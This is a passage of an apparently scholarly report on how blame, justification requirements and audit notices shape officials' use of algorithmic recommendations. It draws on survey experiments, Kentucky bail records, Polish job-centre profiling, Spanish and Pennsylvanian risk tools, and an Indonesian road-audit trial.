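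Still, researchers have solved most of the practical problems in separate studies. The Los Angeles experiment varied a chatbot's accuracy and used questions with known correct answers. Another team worked with agency staff to build a test environment for unemployment insurance, and ran a randomised trial of an AI fact-finding assistant on real past cases. Either design could include an audit notice for a random half of the staff. The agency would have to carry out the audits it announced, because colleagues talk, and a notice they knew to be false would not show how expecting an audit affects their use of the advice.

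## Who is blamed when a decision-maker follows or rejects the tool

An accountability cue works partly through the blame an official expects. A caseworker who expects three times as much blame for wrongly overriding the tool as for wrongly following it will seldom override it. But she may be mistaken about the blame. If her managers and the public judge both errors alike, her agency could tell her so. If they do punish mistaken overrides more, a notice that she is responsible will remind her of a real risk, and the agency would have to change how managers treat overrides.

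### The prediction that following is safer

Some legal scholars expect fear of blame to push officials towards following the tool. Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the ignored score. A judge who follows the score can cite it in her defence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) attributes bail judges' behaviour to a similar belief that part of the blame will fall on the recommendation.

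Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the American public assigns blame this way. Respondents read about a judge deciding whether to grant probation to a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation, and the driver was then involved in another drunk-driving accident, which killed a pedestrian.

The versions differed only in the advice the judge received. In the control version, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge agreed with, or prison, which the judge overrode. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

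The first experiment pooled two samples designed to represent the US population. One was made up of the 923 people who passed attention checks, out of 1,500 who took part in June 2021. The other had 1,842 people from a separate survey panel. The table shows three of the six comparisons with the judge who decided alone.

| Advice and decision | Extra blame (0 to 1 scale) | Extra blame in points (1 to 10 scale) |
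|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended probation, judge agreed | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Algorithm recommended prison, judge overrode it | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Algorithm and probation officer recommended probation, judge agreed | 0.05 | 0.5 |

When the judge agreed with the algorithm, respondents blamed the algorithm as well, but they did not blame the judge any less. They blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, as Surden would expect, but no more than one who agreed with it. Whether the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both made no significant difference.

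All these effects were small, and none of the versions changed how willing respondents were to vote for the judge. Besides lacking advice, the control version differed from the others in other ways. For example, respondents who read about the algorithm learned that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed it. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that such wording could have influenced the answers.

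Comparing agreeing with overriding is more useful to an agency than the comparison with a judge who had no advice, because a caseworker with a fraud score on her screen cannot choose to decide without seeing it. The experiment found no significant difference in blame between agreeing and overriding. A small difference is still possible, but the experiment was large enough to rule out a big one. The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.32. If about 350 people read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.02 more blame for overriding to 0.08 more for agreeing, which rules out anything close to three times as much blame for overriding.

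### What the experiment measures in the model

McLaughlin and Spiess attach an extra loss, Δ, to releases that go against the algorithm's advice and turn out badly. The experiment by Ozer and colleagues comes close to measuring this loss as public blame.

Suppose that a judge without advice expects blame of 0.6 (an invented figure) either for a release that goes wrong or for jailing someone needlessly. To minimise expected blame, she releases defendants whose probability of trouble is at most 0.5. If overriding a recommendation to jail adds 0.06 to the blame for a bad release, her limit falls to 0.6 / 1.26, or about 0.48. If following a recommendation to release adds 0.09, it falls to 0.6 / 1.29, or about 0.47. Public blame would therefore make her slightly more cautious about releasing people whichever recommendation she received, and would hardly make her more likely to follow the tool.

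The experiment did not measure blame for jailing someone needlessly because every judge in it released the defendant, so this section had to invent it. Ozer and colleagues say they could not test this error, since nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have offended. The same gap matters more for a benefits agency. There, paying a forged claim is the closest equivalent of a bad release, though it rarely leads to a death, and stopping an honest family's payments is the equivalent of a needless jailing. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a caseworker may well fear stopping an honest family's payments most, and the experiment does not show whether citing the fraud score would reduce the blame for it.

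### Why agreement did not protect the judge

Ozer and colleagues ran a second experiment in March 2022 to replicate these results and look for an explanation, using only the control version and the two versions with an algorithm alone. Of 3,656 participants, 1,423 passed the attention check. Respondents again blamed the judge slightly more in both versions with an algorithm, but the differences were smaller and no longer significant. This makes it doubtful that using an algorithm increases blame at all. The evidence that it doesn't reduce blame is stronger, since none of the three samples showed a reduction.

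One explanation is that the public sees agreeing with the algorithm as a failure to do the job. Respondents who read that the judge had agreed with it were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who said this assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 66% of the effect of agreeing, but that portion is tiny, at 0.017 on the scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.030). The direction of causation is also uncertain, because respondents who were already angry with the judge may have been more likely to give that answer. Ozer and colleagues warn that such analyses are vulnerable to this kind of confounding.

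If the explanation is right, a caseworker might protect herself better by showing evidence of her own work than by pointing to the score. A note that she had compared the payslips with the bank statements would show that she had used her own judgement, even if she then agreed with the tool and was wrong. Requiring her to justify every decision would produce such notes, but requiring it only for overrides would leave her without one when she follows the tool, which is when, on this account, the public suspects her of not thinking. Ozer and colleagues did not vary whether the judge had examined the case carefully, so they could not test whether such a record reduces blame.

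The average also hides differences between respondents who trusted experts and those who didn't. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge agreed with it, they assigned about 17% less, although that difference is less certain. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority of the sample, blamed the overriding judge more than the judge who had no advice. Surden's prediction may therefore be correct for people with great faith in experts. A caseworker who answers to such people has some reason to think that following the fraud score is safer if they regard it as expert advice, as the managers who chose to buy the tool easily could.

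### Managers who set the pay

According to a press release on ResponseSource, Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers received an AI recommendation and could either follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then decided how large a bonus to pay them. The researchers varied whether managers could see all the recommendations, only one, or none.

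Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision-makers who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better outcome. This penalty is worse than the one Surden describes, in which a judge suffers only if the defendant she releases commits a crime. A penalty that also applies to successful overrides discourages all overrides, as a long override form does. If the penalty is large enough, decision-makers will follow even recommendations they know are wrong.

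The press release does not give the number of participants, the size of the penalty, or the results for each level of visibility, and the researchers do not appear to have published the paper as of October 2026. The size of the penalty matters because a bonus that is 2% smaller would hardly deter anyone. The visibility results would show whether the recommendation influenced managers' judgement, as it must have if they penalised overrides only when they could see it. If they paid the same people less without seeing any recommendation, something else about those decisions must have displeased them.

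The release also claims that workers follow the AI "out of fear of being punished". That is plausible, but workers may also follow advice because they think it is good, and the outline of the experiment doesn't explain how the researchers separated the two motives. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025) goes further, reporting that such penalties exist "in many organisations", which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

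### Penalties for using AI

Other evaluators penalise people for relying on AI. When Almog asked returning freelancers to score other workers, they gave lower scores to those who had switched to the AI's answer more often. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reaction in decisions about pay. Another version of the paper, *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers ten studies with 3,346 participants, who consistently paid less to workers who had used AI tools. This held for both required payments and optional bonuses, and even when the quality of the work was the same. In one study, participants paid real gig workers real money. The best-supported explanation was that participants thought workers who used AI deserved less credit.

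The evaluators in these studies were answering different questions from those in the experiment by Kremer and his co-authors, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues compared workers who had used AI with workers who had not, so they could ask how much of the work was the worker's own. Almog's evaluators were trying to predict future accuracy, and frequent switching can be a bad sign of that. In the experiment by Kremer and his co-authors, every decision-maker had the AI's recommendation, so managers may have thought that following it was normal and that only an overconfident person would depart from it.

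A fraud score is closer to this last situation because it appears on every claim and nobody chooses whether to use it. A caseworker's manager is therefore unlikely to think less of her for having seen it. ChatGPT in a council office is closer to the situation in the studies by Kim and colleagues. An official there who expects colleagues to give her less credit for using it has a reason to hide that she does, as some British council staff apparently do.

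### Delegating to a machine

In a laboratory experiment on delegation, participants gave a lighter punishment to someone who had delegated a task if a machine, rather than another person, caused the failure. This supports the worry that officials could use software to avoid blame, but caseworkers face a different choice. Someone who delegates hands over the task and doesn't see the individual decision, while a caseworker sees each recommendation and can reject it. Observers may find it easier to excuse someone who did not make the final decision.

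Delegation is more like the position of the senior official who buys the scoring system and lets it suspend payments automatically. If the result applies to her, she might be punished less for the system's mistakes than she would be for those of her human staff. Named accountability is meant to prevent this by recording her as the system's owner. The experiment did not include such a record, so it is an open question whether one would change how severely people punish her.

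Citizens do not seem to excuse the organisation as a whole. In a Dutch survey of 2,483 people, respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. This agrees with the American result, in that blaming an algorithm did not relieve the people or institutions behind it of responsibility. But the survey doesn't show how blame would be divided between an agency and its caseworker, so she can't infer much from it about her own position. Citizens may hold the agency fully responsible while the agency holds her responsible.

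### What users and observers think the user contributed

Blame also depends on how much people think the user contributed to the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer ran a laboratory experiment in which one person in each pair made decisions with an automated aid while the other watched. The observers gave too little weight to the aid's capabilities and so overestimated the user's contribution to the outcome. The users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the aid more than to their own limitations.

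Blaming an official for accepting a wrong recommendation could be unfair. Suppose a fraud score is right in 95% of cases, and a caseworker deciding without it is right in 75%. If she cannot tell which scores are wrong, she does best to accept them all, and she will be wrong in one case out of 20. When her manager reviews one of those errors, he sees her name on the file and a mistake that looks obvious in hindsight. He may conclude that she should have caught it, although she would have made more errors overall by trying.

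If she anticipates this reaction, she may start to override the tool to look as if she contributes something. Almog's freelancers did much the same when an evaluator could see how often they switched. A responsibility notice could add to the pressure because it makes her responsible for the whole decision, including the part she could not have improved. Better-informed observers would be part of the remedy. A manager who knows how often the tool is right, and how often staff do better when they depart from it, can judge a single mistake more fairly than one who has only the file.

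### Which judge matters to an official

The experiments disagree partly because different people were judging. Members of the public read about a tragedy and thought the official should have exercised judgement, whatever the algorithm recommended. Participants acting as managers decided on pay and wanted the AI's advice followed. Users blamed the aid more than observers did. Each view makes some sense given the person's role, since a citizen wants an official who thinks, while a manager may want consistent decisions that are easy to defend.

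This explanation is still tentative, because the experiments also differed in what the judges saw. Ozer and colleagues showed only decisions that ended badly, while Kremer and colleagues included overrides that succeeded. Blame ratings also differ from bonus decisions, because a person can think a worker blameless and still not want to reward her. To separate these influences, researchers would have to show citizens and managers the same decisions and ask both groups the same questions.

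For most officials, the manager's opinion probably matters most. A caseworker's manager can open any of her files and influences her workload, appraisal and chances of promotion. A citizen who reads about a bad decision will usually blame the agency because he doesn't know the caseworker's name. Elected judges are different because voters know their names and can remove them. Public opinion also affects the caseworker indirectly when a newspaper story or a parliamentary inquiry changes what her manager fears.

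Her decisions could depend considerably on how much weight she gives each audience. Suppose that citizens assign 1 unit of blame to either error, as the American results roughly suggest for one kind of mistake, while her manager assigns 1 unit to an error made by following the tool and 2 to an error made by overriding it. (The manager's numbers are invented.) If 80% of her concern is about her manager, she expects 1.8 units of blame for a mistaken override, and her threshold for overriding is 1.8 / 2.8, or about 0.64. If a scandal reduces her manager's share of her concern to 20%, the threshold falls to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55, even though the tool and her skill are unchanged.

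A notice that specifies the audience could also change how an official weighs the blame for following the tool against the blame for rejecting it. "Your manager will review this decision" and "The claimant may ask you to explain this decision" both require the official to justify the decision, but to people who may want different things. The usual wording, "You are responsible for this decision", leaves the official to guess whom to have in mind.

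None of these experiments asked serving public managers to judge their own staff, and none compared the blame officials expect with the blame they would actually receive. An agency would need that comparison before trying to correct officials' expectations, and it could get it from a fairly cheap survey. Caseworkers would read closed cases, some with mistaken overrides and some with mistaken agreements, and predict how severely their managers would judge each one. The managers would then judge the same cases without seeing the predictions. The agency could also tell half of the managers that the caseworker's screen had displayed a responsibility notice, since a notice might change how harshly managers judge caseworkers even if it doesn't affect caseworkers' decisions.

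## Records of tools in use in courts and agencies

The experiments on blame used fictional judges and small bonuses. Court and agency records cover real decisions, which can cost a defendant her job while she waits in jail or a judge an election. But governments usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell from the records why officials behaved as they did.

In June 2011, Kentucky added recommendations to a risk score that its judges could already use. The reform was unusually close to an experiment, and Albright used court records to estimate how much the recommendations, apart from the score, changed decisions.

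### Bail decisions by telephone

After an arrest, an American judge decides the conditions for the defendant's release before trial. The judge often sets *money bail*, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

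Kentucky judges made these decisions in a few minutes on the telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court employee called the judge with information about the charges and the incident. The employee also used 12 yes-or-no questions to calculate a score for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added two. Judges heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high, not the score itself.

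| Score | Risk level | Recommendation before June 2011 | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | None | No money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | None | No money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None | None |

The recommendations came from a bill meant to reduce the jail population. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the reform. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing habits would have recommended release only for scores below 4. The legislature had therefore made a policy choice about how much risk to accept that was not determined by the score's predictions.

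### Estimating the effect of the recommendation

The checklist stayed the same from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, so Albright could compare decisions before and after the reform. High-risk defendants served as a control group because they received no recommendation in either period. If judges had become more lenient for some unrelated reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too.

The same bill told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright therefore excluded these offences from the analysis, leaving about 131,000 cases (though one table lists 142,466). Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

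Defendants with very different scores also differ in other ways, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between 13 and 14. After the reform, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of this gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because defendants just below the cut-off were also labeled "moderate" rather than "high" risk and were less likely to have a felony conviction (about 40% compared with 60%). Both differences already existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the gap grew by 6.2 points. This is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who avoided money bail.

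There was one more complication. The reform also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Let *ω* be the share of cases in which judges considered the level before the reform, *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *R* the effect of the recommendation, with both effects in percentage points. Then:

6.2 = *R* + (1 − *ω*)*L*

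Albright estimated *ω* from the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of that line received the same recommendation, so any gap there should reflect the risk level. The gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges considered the level in about 80% of cases before the reform. *L* can then be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, and *R* must lie between 4.6 and 6.2, a 30 to 40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off.

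Earlier drafts gave other figures. McKay reported a 50% increase just below the cut-off from the September 2024 draft, and Albright gave 40% in the November 2024 abstract. The range in the April 2025 version is more cautious, but it is still calculated as if *ω* were exactly 80%. If *ω* were 50%, the same equations would allow an effect as small as zero. The estimate of *ω* is rather uncertain because the records before the reform cover less than three months.

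Albright's other check does not depend on *ω*. It covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so hearing the official level should have made little difference, but the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Together, the two checks make it likely that the reform changed decisions in some way beyond giving judges the predictions, although the exact size of the effect near the cut-off is less certain.

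### What judges had to do to override it

According to Albright, a judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the court employee by telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough. This was a very weak justification requirement, because the judge did not have to cite evidence and the employee who heard the reason was not the judge's superior.

The written law was stricter in some places. The section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes headed *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) provided that a court "shall" release low-risk defendants without money bail. The same applied to moderate-risk defendants, but the court was to consider conditions such as satellite tracking or drug tests. The section referred to the defendant's risk but did not mention the risk tool, so a judge who thought a low-scoring defendant was likely to flee could override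 the tool, set money bail and still claim to be following the statute.

As of 2014, the Kentucky Revised Statutes included the duty to consider the tool's assessment. Albright dates this duty to the 2011 reform. It may have come from another part of that bill, which had about 110 sections.

The 2011 section did require a written order with reasons, but for a different decision, refusing to release a defendant under a scheme that credited $100 towards bail for each day in jail. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result* (2011), covered defendants facing certain drug charges that would normally lead to probation. A judge who refused to release one of them without money bail, because she found him dangerous or likely to flee, also had to write down her reasons.

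Drug defendants and other low-risk defendants both gained a presumption of release on 8 June 2011, but judges had to justify a refusal in writing only for the drug defendants. Researchers could use this difference to test whether written reasons discourage overrides. If they do, release without money bail should have risen more in the drug cases. The comparison would be imperfect because the presumption for drug defendants came from a statute and did not depend on their score. For the same reason, some of Albright's high-risk control group may have gained a presumption of release, in which case the true effect of the recommendations could be slightly larger than the estimate.

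### Did judges fear less blame?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. Before the reform, the judge alone answered for a release that went wrong. Albright told McKay that after the reform, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and *B* the blame the judge expects if he does. Let *d* be the chance that money bail would keep him in jail, and *C* the cost to her of jailing him. She releases him without money bail when *mB* is no more than *dC*, or:

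*m* ≤ *dC* / *B*

Suppose that *d* is 0.5, *C* is 1 and *B* is 4 (these numbers are invented). She then releases defendants whose risk is at most 12.5%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame from 4 to 3, her limit rises to about 16.7%, even though she has learned nothing new about any defendant.

This is the opposite of the pressure in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where a recommendation to jail makes releasing the defendant riskier for the judge. It also has the opposite effect of an accountability cue such as a responsibility notice, which reminds officials that a decision is theirs, because Kentucky's legislature gave judges a way to say that the decision was partly somebody else's.

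Albright contrasts this explanation with one in which recommendations matter only because they help judges predict. Judges who already knew a defendant's risk level would learn nothing from a recommendation based on it, so their decisions should not have changed. Their decisions did change, which is evidence against the prediction explanation but does not by itself show that judges were thinking about blame.

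The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office asked for low bail, against the risk assessment, for a man who went on to kill. A school therapist asked how anyone could let a person go after an algorithm had rated him high-risk. These examples show that some people connect recommendations with blame, but none comes from a Kentucky judge.

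Other explanations fit the records about as well:

- Judges may have wanted to obey the law. The statute said "shall", and a judge can follow an instruction from the legislature without worrying about her reputation.
- The recommendation may have been informative after all. "Moderate" tells a judge that one defendant is riskier than another, but not how risky he is. When the state recommends release for everyone with that label, she may infer that the danger is smaller than she thought.
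- Releasing the defendant became the default. Even a reason of two words takes slightly more effort than agreeing, and judges had only a few minutes for each case.
- The reform may have reminded judges of the harm that jail does, which would raise *C* rather than lower *B*.

In the American survey experiment by Ozer and colleagues, respondents did not blame a judge less for a bad release when an algorithm had recommended it, which is some evidence against the blame explanation. But judges act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame the public would assign, and judges in Kentucky could point to a law as well as an algorithm.

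Comparing judges at different points in the election cycle would be a better test. If blame was the reason, the recommendation should have affected judges who were about to face the voters more than those who had just won a new term. An equal effect in both groups would favour one of the other explanations. It would have been better still to ask judges before and after the reform how much trouble they expected from each kind of mistake, but it is too late to do so.

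Whatever the reason, Albright's result concerns how lenient judges' decisions were, not how many of them were wrong.

### Judges who kept overriding

Kentucky's reform had a large effect on bail decisions but only a small, temporary effect on pretrial release. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, then fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points.

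These figures measure something different from Albright's, although the two seem to conflict. Defendants given money bail are also released if they can pay it. When a judge drops the bail requirement for a defendant who would have paid, the decision is more lenient but the number of people in jail stays the same. Removing minor offences from the jails may also have left defendants whom judges were less willing to release.

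The median judge in Kentucky released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation almost two-thirds of the time. Some judges did so for nearly everyone, and others for fewer than 30%. A tool's recommendations can therefore change many decisions even when officials reject most of them. Having to say "flight risk" on the telephone also did not stop judges from overriding.

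Stevenson and Doleac found less change still in Virginia, which adopted a sentencing risk tool statewide in 2002. The tool was supposed to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders so that judges could give them probation or a shorter sentence. The share of eligible offenders who received such a sentence went from 34% to 33%. The median judge followed the tool's recommendation of leniency in only about 40% of cases.

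Stevenson and Doleac point to how Kentucky and Virginia choose judges. Kentucky's judges face elections and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them, so both have reason to avoid looking soft on crime. In New Jersey, governors who supported reform appoint the judges, and the jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac accept that a low risk score could in theory give a judge "political cover" for leniency, but it seems not to have given most judges in Kentucky and Virginia enough protection. New Jersey made many other changes at the same time, so its example shows only that judges' incentives are one plausible reason for the difference.

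*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a discussion in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, cites research in which judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. After the reform, white defendants had an advantage over Black defendants with the same risk level that they had not had before. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in one of their Dutch experiments. A count of overrides would not reveal this pattern unless the court also recorded which defendants were affected.

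### When overrides make decisions worse

Kentucky's judges did not simply rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations, but whether that was a good thing depends on how good their overrides were. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the quality of judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges also use a risk tool when deciding on release.

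A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct among them simply because she is stricter, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of her defendants, for instance, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the tool only in how much risk she accepts will do as well as the tool in this comparison. She can do better only by knowing something about particular defendants that the score leaves out.

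Some of the people whom the tool would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe whether they would have misbehaved. To address this, the researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. Very lenient judges release most people with a given score, including many whom a strict judge would have jailed. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how everyone with that score would have behaved if released. The results depend on that extrapolation, but they were similar when the researchers extrapolated in several different ways.

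On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, which was also roughly true of the extra overrides by Almog's freelancers.

Strong judges seemed to differ from weak ones mainly in how they used information that the tool did not have. In a survey, strong judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to require bail, while weak judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records. They also had similar politics, experience and demographic backgrounds, although fewer of the strong judges had worked in law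 enforcement.

This makes an override rate a poor basis for holding judges accountable. If a court questioned every judge who overrode the tool in more than 20% of cases, it would question strong and weak judges alike. If it urged all judges to use their own judgement more, it would mostly encourage those whose judgement makes matters worse. The extra overrides might also be worse than the existing ones, because judges presumably already override the tool when they feel most certain.

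A justification requirement might separate the two groups if reviewers read the judges' reasons. "The defendant has started treatment and his sister will drive him to court" contains information that the tool lacks, while "flight risk" only repeats the conclusion. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which factors are worth considering. A form could ask for those factors by name, but nobody seems to have tested one on judges.

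Another result in the study may reflect fear of blame. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, weak judges became much more likely to jail people with low scores. There was no detectable change in misconduct at a given release rate, which suggests that the judges had become stricter but no better at telling defendants apart. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright notes that judges who expect more scrutiny after such an arrest could also respond this way.

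### Polish job centres

Clerks in Poland's job centres had more to fear than Kentucky judges, who risked little by giving a reason. From 2014 to 2019, a computer program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the second could apply for the widest range of services, so someone given the wrong profile could miss out on a training course or a subsidised job.

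Clerks had the final say in principle. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that they could change the profile, but the software recorded the change and they were expected to type a justification. They were not asked to justify accepting the profile. In the simple model of blame and effort, asking for justification only when officials depart from a recommendation makes them follow more wrong recommendations.

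AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to AlgorithmWatch, the labour ministry wanted clerks to have the last word and also wanted more standardised decisions. A clerk who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the computer was safer.

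The figure is weak evidence that a justification requirement discourages overrides. Every job centre had the requirement, so nobody can compare clerks who had to type a justification with clerks who didn't. Lack of time could also explain the figure, even if clerks did not fear their supervisors.

The number of departures may also have been higher than recorded. The program calculated the profile partly from a computer-based interview with fixed answers, including a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could have chosen answers that produced it. The system would then have recorded agreement, and the clerk would not have had to justify an override. Staff have a reason to look for such workarounds when an agency makes overrides burdensome.

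Clerks who agreed with the program were not necessarily following the law. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace how the algorithm came to differ from the legal rules it was meant to carry out. Where the two differed, clerks who overrode the program may have been complying with the statute, yet only they had to explain their decisions.

### Spanish police and Pennsylvanian child welfare

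Spain's VioGén system estimates the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police officers answer a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman receives. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, officers were allowed to raise the level but not lower it. Spanish officials told the New York Times in 2024 that police accepted the software's level about 95% of the time.

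The rule makes that figure difficult to interpret. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to accept it, and this is recorded as agreement. The restriction has a purpose, since a woman given too little protection may be killed. But it means that the 5% of cases with a change show only disagreement from officers who thought the level was too low.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate a family. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can approve an exception. This sounds like a stronger deterrent than a typed justification, yet in 2022 the Associated Press reported research in which staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. (That share covers more than the scores that require a supervisor.)

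Some evidence also suggests that their disagreement was useful. A technical fault led the system to show wrong scores for some families, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could do this because they had heard the caller and seen records of their own. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022), which drew on interviews with staff, found that their reliance on the tool depended on organisational pressures and their knowledge of the family, among other things. Requiring a supervisor's approval may therefore discourage overrides less when staff have strong information and a colleague to discuss it with, though no comparison between offices has tested this.

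### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate is more informative if the agency also knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that *e* of every 100 recommendations are wrong and officials override *o* of them. Then they must have followed at least *e* − *o* wrong recommendations or rejected at least *o* − *e* right ones, whichever is positive. If 20 in 100 Polish profiles had been wrong (an invented figure), clerks who overrode only one in 100 would have let at least 19 errors through. If only one in 100 had been wrong, clerks with the same override rate could have corrected every error without rejecting a correct profile.

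Even if an agency knew the error rate, it would not know why its staff so rarely disagreed with the tool. Staff might find overrides risky or tiresome to justify, lack the time to check, or trust the tool too much, or the tool might nearly always be right. The agency would expect to find different further evidence under each explanation.

| Main reason for few overrides | Official's own decision before seeing the tool's | Overrides if nobody had to justify them | Overrides if staff had more time | Recommendations found wrong on review |
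|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden or risk of justifying them | Often differs | More | About the same | Some or many |
| Lack of time | Hasty, may differ | Slightly more | More | Some or many |
| Too much trust in the tool | Often differs, then changes | About the same | About the same | Some or many |
| A good tool | Rarely differs | About the same | About the same | Few |

Most systems do not collect the data the table requires. An agency would need much the same records as an ideal test, including officials' own initial decisions, independent reviews and the time spent on each file. It should also log whether an official changed any answers before the program calculated its result. Spending little time on a file would suggest that officials lack time or trust the tool too much, while spending a long time and then agreeing would be more consistent with a fear of overriding the tool or with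 the tool being good.

The most useful data would come from varying whether officials must give reasons for their decisions. An agency that plans to require reasons for overrides could introduce the requirement in half of its offices, chosen at random, six months before the others. A third group of offices could require reasons for every decision, including agreement with the tool. Reviewers would count how often officials in each group followed wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. Apart from the reviewers' time, introducing the requirement in stages would cost the same as introducing it all at once.

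## Audits and accountability in government work without algorithms

No trial has tested audit notices on officials who use an algorithm. The closest evidence comes from trials that economists have run in ordinary government work, on real projects with public money. These trials are only indirect evidence about how a caseworker would use a fraud score, but they show whether an audit notice can change what serving officials do, which the Polish and Kentucky records could not show.

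### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, randomly chose which of 608 villages in Java would expect an audit. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Each project cost about $8,900, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages, officials learned at a planning meeting before construction began that the agency would certainly audit their projects. About two months later, a letter from the agency confirmed this and described what the audit would cover. Officials also knew the auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each of the affected subdistricts during construction.

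Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand always blows off the trucks, he also built four short test roads to measure how much material disappears without any theft.

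In villages without the notice, about 28% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19% in villages with it. Olken puts the average reduction at about eight percentage points, or 30%. His estimates range from about five to nine points, depending on the statistical method and whether he includes extras such as culverts, and the lowest is not statistically significant.

The threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, seems to have caused the improvement. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first visit.

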